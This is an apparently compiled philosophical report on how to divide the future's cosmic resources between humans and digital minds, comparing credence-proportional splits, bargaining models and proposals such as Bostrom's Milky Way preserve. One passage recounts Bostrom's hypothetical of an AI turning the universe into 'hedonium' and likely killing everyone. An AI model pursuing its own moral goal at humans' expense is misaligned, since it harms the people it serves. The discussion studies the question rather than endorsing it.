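# Dividing the future's resources between humans and digital minds: moral parliaments, bargaining and value comparison

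## What is being divided, and which moral views disagree about it?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether any exist yet. Philosophers have begun to ask what humans would owe such minds, including what share of resources. Advanced technology could open up far more energy and matter than people now use, first in the solar system and then around other stars. Some moral views favour using all of it for human beings. Others favour using it wherever it produces the most value, which may well mean digital minds. A person who takes both kinds of view seriously needs a rule for dividing the resources, and the proposed rules give very different answers. One divides resources in proportion to how probable each view seems. Others simulate a vote or a negotiation between the views, or measure the value each view assigns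 on a common scale and add it up.

The quantity at issue is the human share, h, which is the fraction of all available resources that goes to humans. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the affectable universe (the region that a civilisation starting from Earth could still influence) contains about 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. A billionth of that is 20 galaxies, or more than a thousand stars for each person now alive. A human share that looks insultingly small as a percentage could still make everyone extremely rich.

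### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

The conflict arises only if a system running on a computer can benefit from resources. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) start from substrate independence, the thesis that a system with the right computational structure can have conscious experiences whatever it is made of, including silicon. They offer their propositions tentatively, and some philosophers, including John Searle, hold conflicting views. However, on theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a goal-directed program might have interests even if it felt nothing.

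The central idea, the super-beneficiary, comes from an earlier paper by the same pair, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020). A super-beneficiary is a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being. The term replaces Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require all of them. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but pointed out that a large enough number of lives has a similar effect. Software makes it easy to create large numbers of digital minds.

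Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to super-beneficiaries. The simplest is copying. A program can be copied exactly and almost instantly, so a population of digital minds could grow until it ran out of hardware or energy. Digital minds could also need less energy to live. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, or 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, though it would need more hardware to do so. This speed would let a single individual use more resources. A digital billionaire could perhaps buy a thousand extra years of life, which a human billionaire cannot do.

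Digital minds could also feel more pleasure than humans do. An injury can cost an animal all its future offspring within seconds, while no single meal gains it anything comparable, so natural selection favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. It also produced boredom and tolerance, which dull repeated pleasures. An engineered mind need not inherit any of these traits. The remaining routes include minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy (such as that a certain red button be pressed at least once), minds that excel at friendship or achievement, and minds much larger or smaller than a human's.

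Some of these routes are weaker than others. Shulman and Bostrom call pleasures beyond the human range more speculative, and the idea of superhumanly strong preferences is problematic because there is no common unit for measuring one agent's preferences against another's. But copying and low running costs are enough to produce the conflict over resources on almost any theory of well-being that counts digital minds at all.

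### The impartial view and the human-centred view

The impartial view favours using resources wherever they produce the most value, whoever benefits. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, is the standard example. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian view implies that humans ought to give them everything and, once humans are of no further use, perish.

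Few people would accept that, but the reasoning behind it is hard to reject. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Ordinary policies already lead partway to the same outcome. If a government pays everyone an equal basic income and digital minds multiply quickly, the payment soon falls below what keeps a human alive. Spending the money where it does the most good would mean buying a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

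The human-centred view gives human beings a special claim on resources. People reach it from several directions, and the direction matters.

Some people start from the principle that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", in Jan Narveson's phrase. On this view, there is no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing humans. Nicholas Agar has similarly argued that humans have reason to oppose the creation of beings whose claims would outweigh their own. The strict version of the principle has two problems. It gives the present generation no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, and it gives humans no priority once digital minds exist, because it then applies to those minds too. A milder version, which gives existing people extra weight without absolute priority, avoids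 the first problem.

Others appeal to partiality. Parents may favour their own children, and states spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners, without anyone claiming that the outsiders have lower moral status. Perhaps humans may favour humans in the same way. This argument still applies once digital minds exist, so it is the stronger of the two, but it doesn't separate humans from digital minds as neatly as its defenders want, because a digital colleague or adviser may be closer to a person than a human stranger on another continent. Defenders also need to answer Shulman and Bostrom's question of how such a privilege would differ from doctrines of racial supremacy.

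Many non-utilitarian theories also forbid taking what belongs to someone, even when someone else would gain more from it. This rule protects what humans already have, but it is less clear what it implies for galaxies that nobody owns.

Forethought describes two opposite ways a society could go wrong. If people own digital beings as they now own software, those beings may fare far worse than they could have. If digital beings get full voting rights and soon outnumber humans, almost everything worthwhile might be lost, on any view that there is something distinctively valuable in human values.

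### Acting without knowing which view is right

A reasonable person could hardly be certain of either view. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give three reasons to be modest about contested moral claims: ethics is difficult, careful people disagree about it, and humans are generally overconfident. They cite research in which people who called themselves 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can test moral beliefs this way, but it would be odd if people were not overconfident about those too.

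Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about moral questions, such as whether a program's pain counts for as much as a human's, rather than factual ones, such as (at least largely) whether the program can feel pain. A decision-maker's credence in a moral view is the probability she assigns to its being correct. An option's choiceworthiness on a given view is how strongly that view favours it, expressed as a number where the view allows it.

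MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case that resembles dividing the cosmos on a small scale. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive with a disability, at a welfare level of 50. If Charlotte gets it all, she will reach 100. If Susan splits it, each patient will reach 49. Susan gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving everything to Anne, splitting the drug and giving everything to Charlotte score 50, 49 and 0 on the first view, and 50, 98 and 100 on the second. Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, but it seems the only sensible choice because it achieves 98% of the best available score whichever view is true.

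That verdict has proved hard to turn into a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) reviews the main candidates. Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows the view in which she has most credence. If she considers only the two views above, raising her credence in the impartial view from 49% to 51% would take humans from receiving everything to receiving nothing. The rule's recommendation also depends on how finely she distinguishes views. If she counts hundreds of variants, she may have less than 1% credence in her favourite. Johan Gustafsson once defended the rule but has given it up, because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some available alternative on every view the person takes seriously.

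Under My Favourite Option, one instead chooses the act most likely to be right. This rules out splitting Susan's drug, since splitting is certain to be slightly wrong. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does, and MacAskill and colleagues defend it for cases where the moral views are comparable. But it requires an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement of how much is at stake on one view relative to another, and philosophers have no agreed way to make one.

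Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, grants that a baker who suspects there is arsenic in a syrup bottle must not use it. But he argues that a diner who is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible, and is right, does nothing wrong by ordering steak. To hedge, she would have to care about rightness as such, which Weatherson regards as a kind of fetishism. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if moral credences determined how a person should act, a slaveholder convinced of his duty to beat his slaves would be blameless for doing it, when in fact he is blameworthy. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, considers the project "doomed to failure", in part because everyone can in principle know moral truths and ignorance of them is arguably no excuse.

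MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of fetishism by saying that a decent person cares about both the suffering and whether she is acting wrongly. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies to Harman by focusing on the credences people ought to have rather than the ones they happen to have, which would take away the slaveholder's excuse.

If the sceptics are right, the true moral view determines the correct human share, and nobody's credences affect it. That is little help to a person who has to choose. People who are each sure of opposite views would also still need a rule for sharing one universe. In that case, the weights in the calculation would represent the number of people who hold each view, or their bargaining power, and most of the arithmetic would stay the same.

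### A model with two views

The rules are easier to compare using a model with explicit formulas. The model below is this report's own illustration, and the formulas don't come from any of the works cited.

On the impartial view, a split that gives humans a share h of the resources scores 1 − h. The score falls linearly as h rises because each extra unit of resources given to super-beneficiaries adds the same amount of value. This formula leaves out the well-being of the humans who live on h, which the view also counts, but the effect is small enough to ignore. Even if digital minds were only 120 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, the corrected score would be about 1 − 0.99h.

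On the human-centred view, a split scores h/(h + k), where h is the share that goes to humans and k is a small positive number. The formula expresses satiation, which means that extra resources add less and less value according to a view. The score is one half when h equals k, so a small k means that humans need only a little before further resources hardly matter.

The scores can be interpreted in terms of gambles, and Forethought defines the value of a future in the same way. If a split scores 0.9 on some view, a person guided by that view would be indifferent between getting the split for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of the best split according to that view and a 10% chance of the worst. (This is very slightly inexact for the satiating view, because its formula peaks at 1/(1 + k), just below 1.) The model leaves open whether 0.9 on one view matters as much as 0.9 on the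 other, which is an intertheoretic comparison.

A human-centred view need not satiate. The linear variant scores a split as h, so a split gets the top score only if humans receive the whole cosmos. The table sets k at 0.00001, which fits Shulman and Bostrom's guess about how far a very small share would satisfy people.

| Human share h | Impartial view, 1 − h | Human-centred view, h/(h + k) | Linear human-centred view, h |
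|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99998 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99999 | 1 |

With satiation, the human-centred score makes nearly all its gains before h reaches 0.001, and by then the impartial score has dropped by only 0.001. A guaranteed human share of 0.001 is worth 0.999 on the impartial view and 0.990 on the human-centred view. A coin toss between everything for humans and everything for digital minds is worth only about 0.5 on each, so adherents of both views should much prefer the guaranteed share. In the linear variant, the human-centred and impartial scores add up to 1 in every row, so whatever one side gains the other loses, and no split is better than the coin toss for both. Susan's case resembles the one with satiation, because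 half the drug already gives Anne 49 of the 50 points she could get.

Which variant is more plausible depends on why someone favours humans. Satiation is natural for a person who cares about the people now alive, or about humanity having a secure and flourishing home, because one life can use only so much. But even if each person gains less and less from extra resources, those resources can always support more people, so someone who values each additional human life for its own sake will end up close to the linear variant. Forethought calculates that, on linear views in general, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

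Forethought is also doubtful about satiation as a theory of value. If the upper limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast, then humans can change the total only slightly, and value is almost linear over so small a range. Real satiation requires a limit on the difference that humanity itself makes, and views with such a limit have other problems. These doubts count for less against the human-centred view, because a special claim on resources need not be a theory of how good the universe is, and such a claim can be met in full.

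A more serious gap in the model is that the human-centred score does not depend on what happens in the other 1 − h, even though this would matter a great deal on some satiating views. If a view adds up good and bad things separately and caps the good, Forethought calculates that one part in 10²² of bad things across the affectable universe is enough to lose half of all achievable value. A person with such a view could be content with a tiny human share but still object to the arrangement if the digital minds in the remainder might suffer.

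## What splits between humans and digital minds have been proposed?

The best-known proposals give humans a very small fraction of all resources. Nick Bostrom suggests reserving one galaxy. He and Carl Shulman also consider reserving a ten-thousandth of the total. Seth Baum and Andrea Owe would set aside Earth and a surrounding region of unspecified size.

### The Milky Way preserve

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers building an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. Such an AI might be terrible for humans. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. This would probably kill everyone, because human brains are not the most efficient way of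 producing pleasure.

Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and animals and letting the AI use everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies, to produce pleasure. He describes this as a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". Humans could still build civilisations in the Milky Way that could last for billions of years. He concedes that anyone who prefers this outcome does not put acting permissibly above everything else, but he thinks they can still place great weight on morality.

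Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disputes that last claim. He argues that whoever programs the AI is choosing only what happens in the Milky Way, so the hedonium in other galaxies is irrelevant to that choice. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ flourishing beings, while the alternative would hold 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suggests that pointing to the fraction may be as misguided as excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive. He still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

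Häggström is right that a small fractional loss doesn't make the preserve permissible by utilitarian standards. A total utilitarian with a free choice would take the Milky Way too. The fraction starts to matter when giving up the galaxy brings some benefit in return. If the Milky Way is a hundred-billionth of the total, a total utilitarian should give it up to avoid even a one-in-ten-billion risk of losing everything, and a fight with people who want humanity to survive surely carries a bigger risk than that. So Bostrom's reasoning is better as an argument for a deal than as a defence of what a lone programmer may do.

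The fraction depends on which galaxies count. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) distinguishes the region a civilisation can affect from the region it can observe, and only the affectable region can be divided. Forethought counts 20 billion affectable galaxies, which makes the preserve 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, five times the fraction that Bostrom's figure implies. Giving up either fraction is a negligible loss on the impartial view, but the preserve is worth just as little on the linear human-centred view.

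In 2025 Forethought described the same split as a trade between groups of people. In its example, most people have common-sense values and would be happy with a "common-sense utopia", roughly a society like today's without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things people now want. A smaller group consists of total utilitarians. The majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy, which gives each group a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. Forethought thinks such a trade might be possible even if one group were much smaller than the other, so the size of each group's territory here depends on what the group wants rather than how many members it has.

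### A ten-thousandth of all resources

In their paper on digital minds (drafted in 2020, published in 2021), Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They say C is approximately 99.99% as good as B from a total utilitarian perspective. From an ordinary human perspective, C "may also be 90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer. They conclude that it seems attractive, in advance, to make both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C.

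Shulman and Bostrom give four possible reasons for accepting that exchange: hedging against moral error, respecting moral pluralism, game theory and realpolitik. These reasons could easily support different shares. A share chosen as a hedge should presumably depend on how likely the human-centred view is to be correct, while one based on realpolitik should depend on how much power humans have when the division takes place, which might be very little. They don't say which of the four reasons leads to 0.01%, and the figure seems to be an example of a very small share rather than the result of a calculation.

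It is also unclear who the parties are. Shulman and Bostrom's percentages compare two standards of evaluation, the total utilitarian's and the ordinary human's. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents policy C as a bargain between humans and digital minds that would leave the digital minds almost as well off as if they had taken everything. A human philosopher can weigh the total utilitarian's standard before any digital mind exists, but a bargain can't take place until there are digital minds to bargain with.

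Shulman and Bostrom come closest to a rule for moral uncertainty when they discuss whether it is good to create new happy beings. They say that, depending on how a person handles her uncertainty about this, the best choice might be to spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even if she thinks this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. Or it might be to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if she thinks those resources would probably do more good elsewhere. They find the second conclusion more plausible but do not say how much to set aside.

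They also say that a compromise should include measures against the highly efficient production of suffering, even if humans lose something as a result. Both sides could support this, because humans can thrive without anyone creating superhumanly bad lives, and total utilitarians and many others care a great deal about avoiding such lives. These measures would go some way towards satisfying a person who is content with a small human share but worried about what happens in the rest.

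To explain why digital minds should tolerate a privileged human minority, Shulman and Bostrom point out that people already accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain than to describe.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose that humanity preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other Earth-life, and "radically optimise" the rest of the cosmos. Optimising here means rearranging matter so that it serves some moral criterion as well as possible, which might involve turning a planet into a giant mind. They present the split as what people should ask of a genie that will grant humanity one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, but cannot do its own moral reasoning. They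 leave open where the boundary should run, what the optimisation should aim at and what should happen inside the preserve. The journal *Futures* published a version under Baum's name alone in April 2026, and Baum describes it as a "rough proposal" in *Publications*, an online list of research papers.

Such splits appeared in fiction before they appeared in the academic literature. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), biological and enhanced humans keep Earth while computerised intelligences run on hardware across the solar system. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), AIs occupy Earth and the inner solar system and humans have to move outwards.

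Baum and Owe mainly argue that the binary is a good compromise. People who want to preserve Earth-life give up its chance to spread through space, and people who want to optimise the cosmos give up the region around Earth. The preserve could cover the solar system or even the whole galaxy and still leave almost everything for optimisation, because the Sun is one of 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars in the Milky Way, which is itself one of 10¹¹ to 10¹² galaxies. Earth-life would also lose little, since its activity beyond the solar system so far consists of five probes and some astronomy.

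An optimiser could object that what matters is how good a thing can be, not what it is now. Someone who values ecosystems for their richness might reasonably turn a desert into a forest, and by the same logic humans should let the genie turn Earth into something better. Baum and Owe accept this logic and agree that the binary is suboptimal by this standard. They also firmly reject favouring a species merely because it is that species. They still find the overall case for the binary stronger, but admit they cannot definitively refute the optimiser. Their reply therefore rests on the value of compromise and hedging, and gives little reason to change course to someone who is certain of the impartial view and powerful enough to act on it.

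The opposite objection is that nobody should optimise any of the cosmos. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even where nothing lives, because those processes created everything, including life. Some also think it geocentric to impose Earth's values on other worlds. Baum and Owe reply that turning Earth into a dead planet would be almost unthinkable, so turning dead planets into places like Earth, or better, seems clearly good.

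That reply may well be right about value, but it does not show that the binary is a compromise for everyone. Someone who wants the whole cosmos left alone would lose nearly everything she cares about. Forethought likewise notes that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe however they are allocated. The compromise can satisfy people who want to preserve things with little sacrifice only if most of what they want to preserve is nearby.

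Another objection is that there should be no boundary, because optimised beings and Earth-life could live together and benefit each other. Baum and Owe doubt this, since little of Earth would remain as it is. If the optimised beings enjoyed having Earth-life around, they might prefer a whole planet of it to a few pets.

Baum and Owe also give two practical arguments for the binary. The first is that a dispute over the cosmos might lead to war, possibly nuclear war, and rival groups might agree on the binary instead. The second is that if the optimisation went wrong and filled the rest of the universe with worthless smiley faces, there would still be value on Earth, provided the boundary held.

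### Why these arguments do not settle the share

Each of these proposals relies on each side losing little, but a wide range of shares would meet that condition. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that humans would be at least 90% satisfied with a 0.01% share. If humans got 10%, a total utilitarian would still get 90% of the best outcome, and humans would have a thousand times as much as with 0.01%. Any share in between would leave both sides with at least 90% of what they want. The two ends of that range differ by almost 2 billion galaxies.

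The proposals also differ widely in how much they give humans, despite their similar justifications. If policy C applied to the whole affectable universe, humans would get 2 million galaxies, compared with one under the Milky Way preserve. Bostrom defends both figures by saying that the other side would barely notice the loss.

Choosing a share within the range requires deciding either how a small loss on one view compares with a small gain on another, or what each side could insist on. None of these proposals derives a share from a vote, a bargaining formula or an expected-value calculation. Baum and Owe come closest. They suggest that the binary split might be the best arrangement rather than a compromise, because preserving things may be worth more than optimising them on Earth, with its rich biosphere, and less elsewhere. The boundary would then belong where the two values are equal,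 but they do not estimate either value. They also consider dividing the outer cosmos into slices so that each moral faction can optimise its own. The slices need not be equal, and their sizes would depend on a moral or political process that nobody has yet designed.

### Calibrating the model

Shulman and Bostrom's guess is still useful, because it supplies a value for k in the illustrative two-view model. The human-centred score there is h/(h + k). If a human share of 0.0001 scores 0.9, then

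0.0001/(0.0001 + k) = 0.9, so k = 0.0001/9 = 1/90,000, or about 0.0000111.

The earlier table rounded this to 0.00001. With the more exact value, a human share of 0.001% scores 0.474 instead of 0.5, and the scores for larger shares barely change.

The 90% figure is uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom say only that policy C "may" be that good for humans, and their only support is the expected size of the future economy. The value of k would be 1/990,000 if 0.01% of resources gave humans 99% of what they want, and 1/10,000 if that share gave them half.

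Whether a 0.01% share would be enough for humans depends on how much the economy grows. Forethought puts global wealth today at $400 trillion, and 0.01% of that is $40 billion, or about $5 per person. The world would have to become 10,000 times richer before 0.01% of its wealth equalled what people own now. The resources of even one galaxy would make it far richer than that, but fixing the human share at 0.01% while the economy was still small would be a disaster for humans.

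A deeper problem is that people's needs depend on an absolute amount of resources, whereas k is a fraction of the total. With k at 1/90,000, the Milky Way preserve scores only 0.0000045 on the human-centred view, even though it contains at least a dozen stars for every person now alive. Anyone who thinks, as Bostrom seems to, that humans could live wonderfully in one galaxy must choose a far smaller k. In one illustration, Forethought gives a common-sense utopia confined to the solar system a score of 0.8 on views that put an upper limit on value, which points to an even smaller k. The table converts each judgement into a value of k, assuming 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. Bostrom gives no percentage for the galaxy, so the 0.9 in that row is an assumption.

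| What humans receive | Human share h | Human-centred score | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of everything (Shulman and Bostrom) | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The Milky Way (Bostrom) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.9 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| The solar system (Forethought) | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The largest k in the table is more than 10¹⁷ times the smallest, although all three rows describe people who are mostly satisfied.

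The guess could also be wrong in the other direction, because human wants might never be fully satisfied. Forethought thinks a person could coherently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. People also tend to imagine that some good just out of reach would nearly satisfy them, then want more once they have it. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even extremely wealthy people will not spend most of their money altruistically.

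This evidence bears more on what people would demand than on what they are owed under a moral view. Some of the desires for more also give humanity as a whole no reason to claim a larger share. If two people each want a larger art installation than the other has, doubling the human share will not satisfy both. But for someone who does hold the linear view, a 0.01% share is worth only 0.01% as much as the whole.

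Finally, the guess fixes only one point on the curve. A function that levels off faster could also give 0.9 at a share of 0.01% and be practically at 1 by 0.1%, where h/(h + k) still has about 1% to gain. The formula therefore assumes that humans keep benefiting from larger shares, and the choice of k adds to this. Of the three values in the table, 1/90,000 is the one at which humans need the most resources, 2 million galaxies, to be 90% satisfied.

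## What human share follows from dividing resources in proportion to credence?

The simplest rule divides resources in proportion to credence, so a person with x% credence in a moral view uses x% of her resources as that view recommends. Someone whose credence is split evenly between the impartial and human-centred views would therefore reserve half of all resources for humans, or about 10 billion galaxies. That share is 5,000 times the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom considered.

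### The case for splitting

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call the rule Proportionality and introduce it with the case of Jane, who is about to give away her fortune. She takes seriously one moral theory on which she should fund deworming pills for distant children and another on which she should fund local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and gather that many people feel the same.

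Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a different answer. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the deworming theory, and on each theory a dollar for its own cause is five times as good as a dollar for the other. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when she gives everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this result against the method.

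Kaczmarek and colleagues concede that a literal split can be wasteful. In another case, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. Total utilitarianism favors funding a fertility charity, and anti-natalism favors funding contraception. If she gives half to each, the two gifts cancel out. Both theories rank buying malaria nets above this even split, although neither ranks it first. They score the even split at 0 on both theories and spending everything on nets at 3 on both.

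To handle such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues model moral uncertainty as a market. Each theory has an imagined representative, who owns a share of the resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. She can spend her share as she likes or make deals with the other representatives. In the deworming case neither representative has anything to offer the other, so each spends her own money, which produces the proportional split. In the fertility case both gain by buying nets. Jane departs from the proportional split only when a deal leaves both representatives better off. If several deals would do so, they choose between them with the Nash bargaining solution, which here picks the deal with the largest product of gains.

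Two earlier papers developed the same idea. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, adds deals that stretch over time. In one example, a person gives equal credence to two theories and receives two batches of 100 resource units. How she spends the first batch matters more under one theory, and how she spends the second matters more under the other. If each theory's representative spends half of each batch, the outcome scores 750 on both theories. If they trade so that each controls the whole batch that matters more under its theory, the outcome scores 1,100 on both. Representatives can also insure each other against future choices in which one has more to lose. Lloyd doesn't use the Nash solution because it only works for views that rank gambles by their expected value, and not all moral views do.

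*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives a rougher sketch, called "internal bargaining". Representatives who want the same thing pool their resources. If their projects conflict, they look for a trade, and if the projects are unrelated, they divide the resources. Dividing the cosmos seems to fit the last case, since humans in one galaxy need not interfere with digital minds in another.

Some choices have no middle option, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two people. One way to extend the rule to them is to hold a lottery in which each representative's chance of winning equals the credence in her theory. This is close to proportional chances voting. If a resource comes in indivisible units, Lloyd holds a separate lottery for each unit. If 20 billion galaxies were divided this way between two sides with equal credence, each side would almost certainly receive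 half the galaxies, give or take a few hundred thousand.

### The practice of large donors

Philanthropists already do something similar, called worldview diversification. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the grantmaker (formerly Open Philanthropy) divides its money among four worldviews, each a set of moral and empirical assumptions. One focuses on global health and well-being, one on global catastrophes, one on scientific progress and one on animals as well as humans. The grantmaker generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview, because it doubts that any single scale can measure them all. It has no precise formula and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any one standard.

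Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that separate budgets lead to inconsistent relative values. A donor might decline to buy a benefit from one budget at a price they would pay from another, so they could do better on both worldviews by moving money between the budgets. Allowing trades between the budgets would remove some of this waste, which is one reason to prefer the market version of the rule to the version without trades.

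Coefficient Giving also has a reason to diversify that would apply even if all moral values could be measured on one scale. Each worldview offers a limited number of excellent opportunities, and when these run out, a donor does more good by funding another worldview's. This reason does not support an even split of the cosmos if value on the human-centred view levels off as humans get more resources, because the excellent opportunities for humans would then run out long before humans held 10 billion galaxies.

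### Half for humans, whatever they need

In the two-view model, the human share under this rule equals the credence in the human-centred view. It does not depend on k, the constant that sets how quickly that view satiates. At 50% credence, humans get half of the cosmos whether 2 million galaxies, one galaxy or the solar system would have been enough to satisfy them. They also get half if the human-centred view is linear. The table uses k = 1/90,000, the value that fits Shulman and Bostrom's guess.

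| Credence in the human-centred view | Human share h | Human-centred score | Impartial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.9989 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.99998 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.1 |

Raising the human share from 1% to 50% adds only 0.0011 to the human-centred score but lowers the impartial score from 0.99 to 0.5. Oddly, the rule produces its best compromises for people with very little credence in the human-centred view. A person with 1% credence in it gets a split that scores at least 0.99 on both views, while a person with 50% credence gets one that scores only 0.5 on the impartial view.

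The rule works much better for Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, than for the cosmos. Her credences are even, so under the rule she would split the drug, which is close to the best option on both of her views. Half the cosmos, by contrast, is nearly as good as all of it on the human-centred view but only half as good on the impartial view.

Lloyd would probably be glad that k drops out. The scores in the model describe attitudes to gambles, so a curve that flattens represents risk aversion, and Lloyd thinks a view should not get a smaller share for being risk-averse. That seems right if risk aversion is all the curve represents. But in this model the curve flattens because humans have less and less use for additional galaxies, which is surely relevant to how many they should get.

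### When the two sides would trade

Renegotiating could not benefit both representatives, even though the human-centred one holds 49% of the cosmos that she barely needs. In the model she has at least some use for it, and the impartial representative can offer her only other resources in return, so any transfer leaves one of them better off and the other worse off. Economists call such an allocation Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Gambles would not help either, because the impartial representative cares only about the average outcome of a gamble, and the human-centred one would always rather have that average for certain.

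This result depends on the human-centred score continuing to rise with the human share, however slightly. Suppose it stopped rising at a human share of 1%, because that share met humanity's special claim in full. The human-centred representative would then be indifferent to how her other 49% was used. In a similar case discussed by Kaczmarek and colleagues, George can donate his savings to save a child's life or buy his dream car. The common-sense theory he mostly believes permits either, but a more demanding theory in which he has some credence requires him to donate. They conclude that he may spend the common-sense theory's share of his savings either way. By the same reasoning, any human share from 1% to 50% would be acceptable.

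It is hard to believe that so much depends on whether a nearly flat curve is exactly flat. The verdict about George also fits badly with the bargaining theory that Kaczmarek and colleagues use. One of its axioms rules out any outcome that could be improved for one side without making the other worse off, and keeping the surplus is such an outcome.

Trade becomes possible once the two sides value different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* mentions differences over which natural resources matter, where they are, how soon they become available and how much risk is acceptable. Location is the obvious difference for humans. Suppose the human-centred representative cares only about the Milky Way, and having all of it would score 0.9. If the two sides split every region evenly, she gets half of the Milky Way, which scores 0.82, and half of every other galaxy. She can trade her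 half of the other galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way. Her score then rises to 0.9, the impartial score rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the human share falls from half of the cosmos to a single galaxy.

The terms of that swap are less obvious if the human-centred representative has even a slight use for distant galaxies. The impartial representative would give up half of the Milky Way for anything more than half a galaxy elsewhere, so she might keep nearly all of her 10 billion galaxies. This swap and the original one would both leave each side better off than no deal. The market model therefore needs a bargaining formula to set how many galaxies she gives up, and the human share depends almost entirely on which formula is used.

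Guarantees of safety could also be worth a great deal. Suppose humans hold half of the cosmos and face a 1% risk of losing everything to the digital minds in the other half. The impartial representative decides which digital minds to create, so she could offer to create only ones that would leave humans alone. On the human-centred view, an unsafe half is worth 0.99, the same as a perfectly safe share of 0.11%. The human-centred representative should therefore be willing to give up almost all of her half for the guarantee. If the safeguards took few resources, both sides would gain from any safe human share between 0.11% and 50%.

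Forethought also describes "hybrid goods", which serve two views at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to build a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Digital minds that carried on human friendships and traditions might also be a hybrid good, but only if the human-centred view gave them some weight. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a related case, in which owners care most about their private projects but somewhat about a common cause. Without an agreement, each would spend her resources on her own projects, but all of them could gain by agreeing to fund the common cause together. If both views are linear and each favours its own very specific use of matter, Forethought thinks a deal is unlikely to achieve much more than separate shares would.

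### Does it matter how much is at stake?

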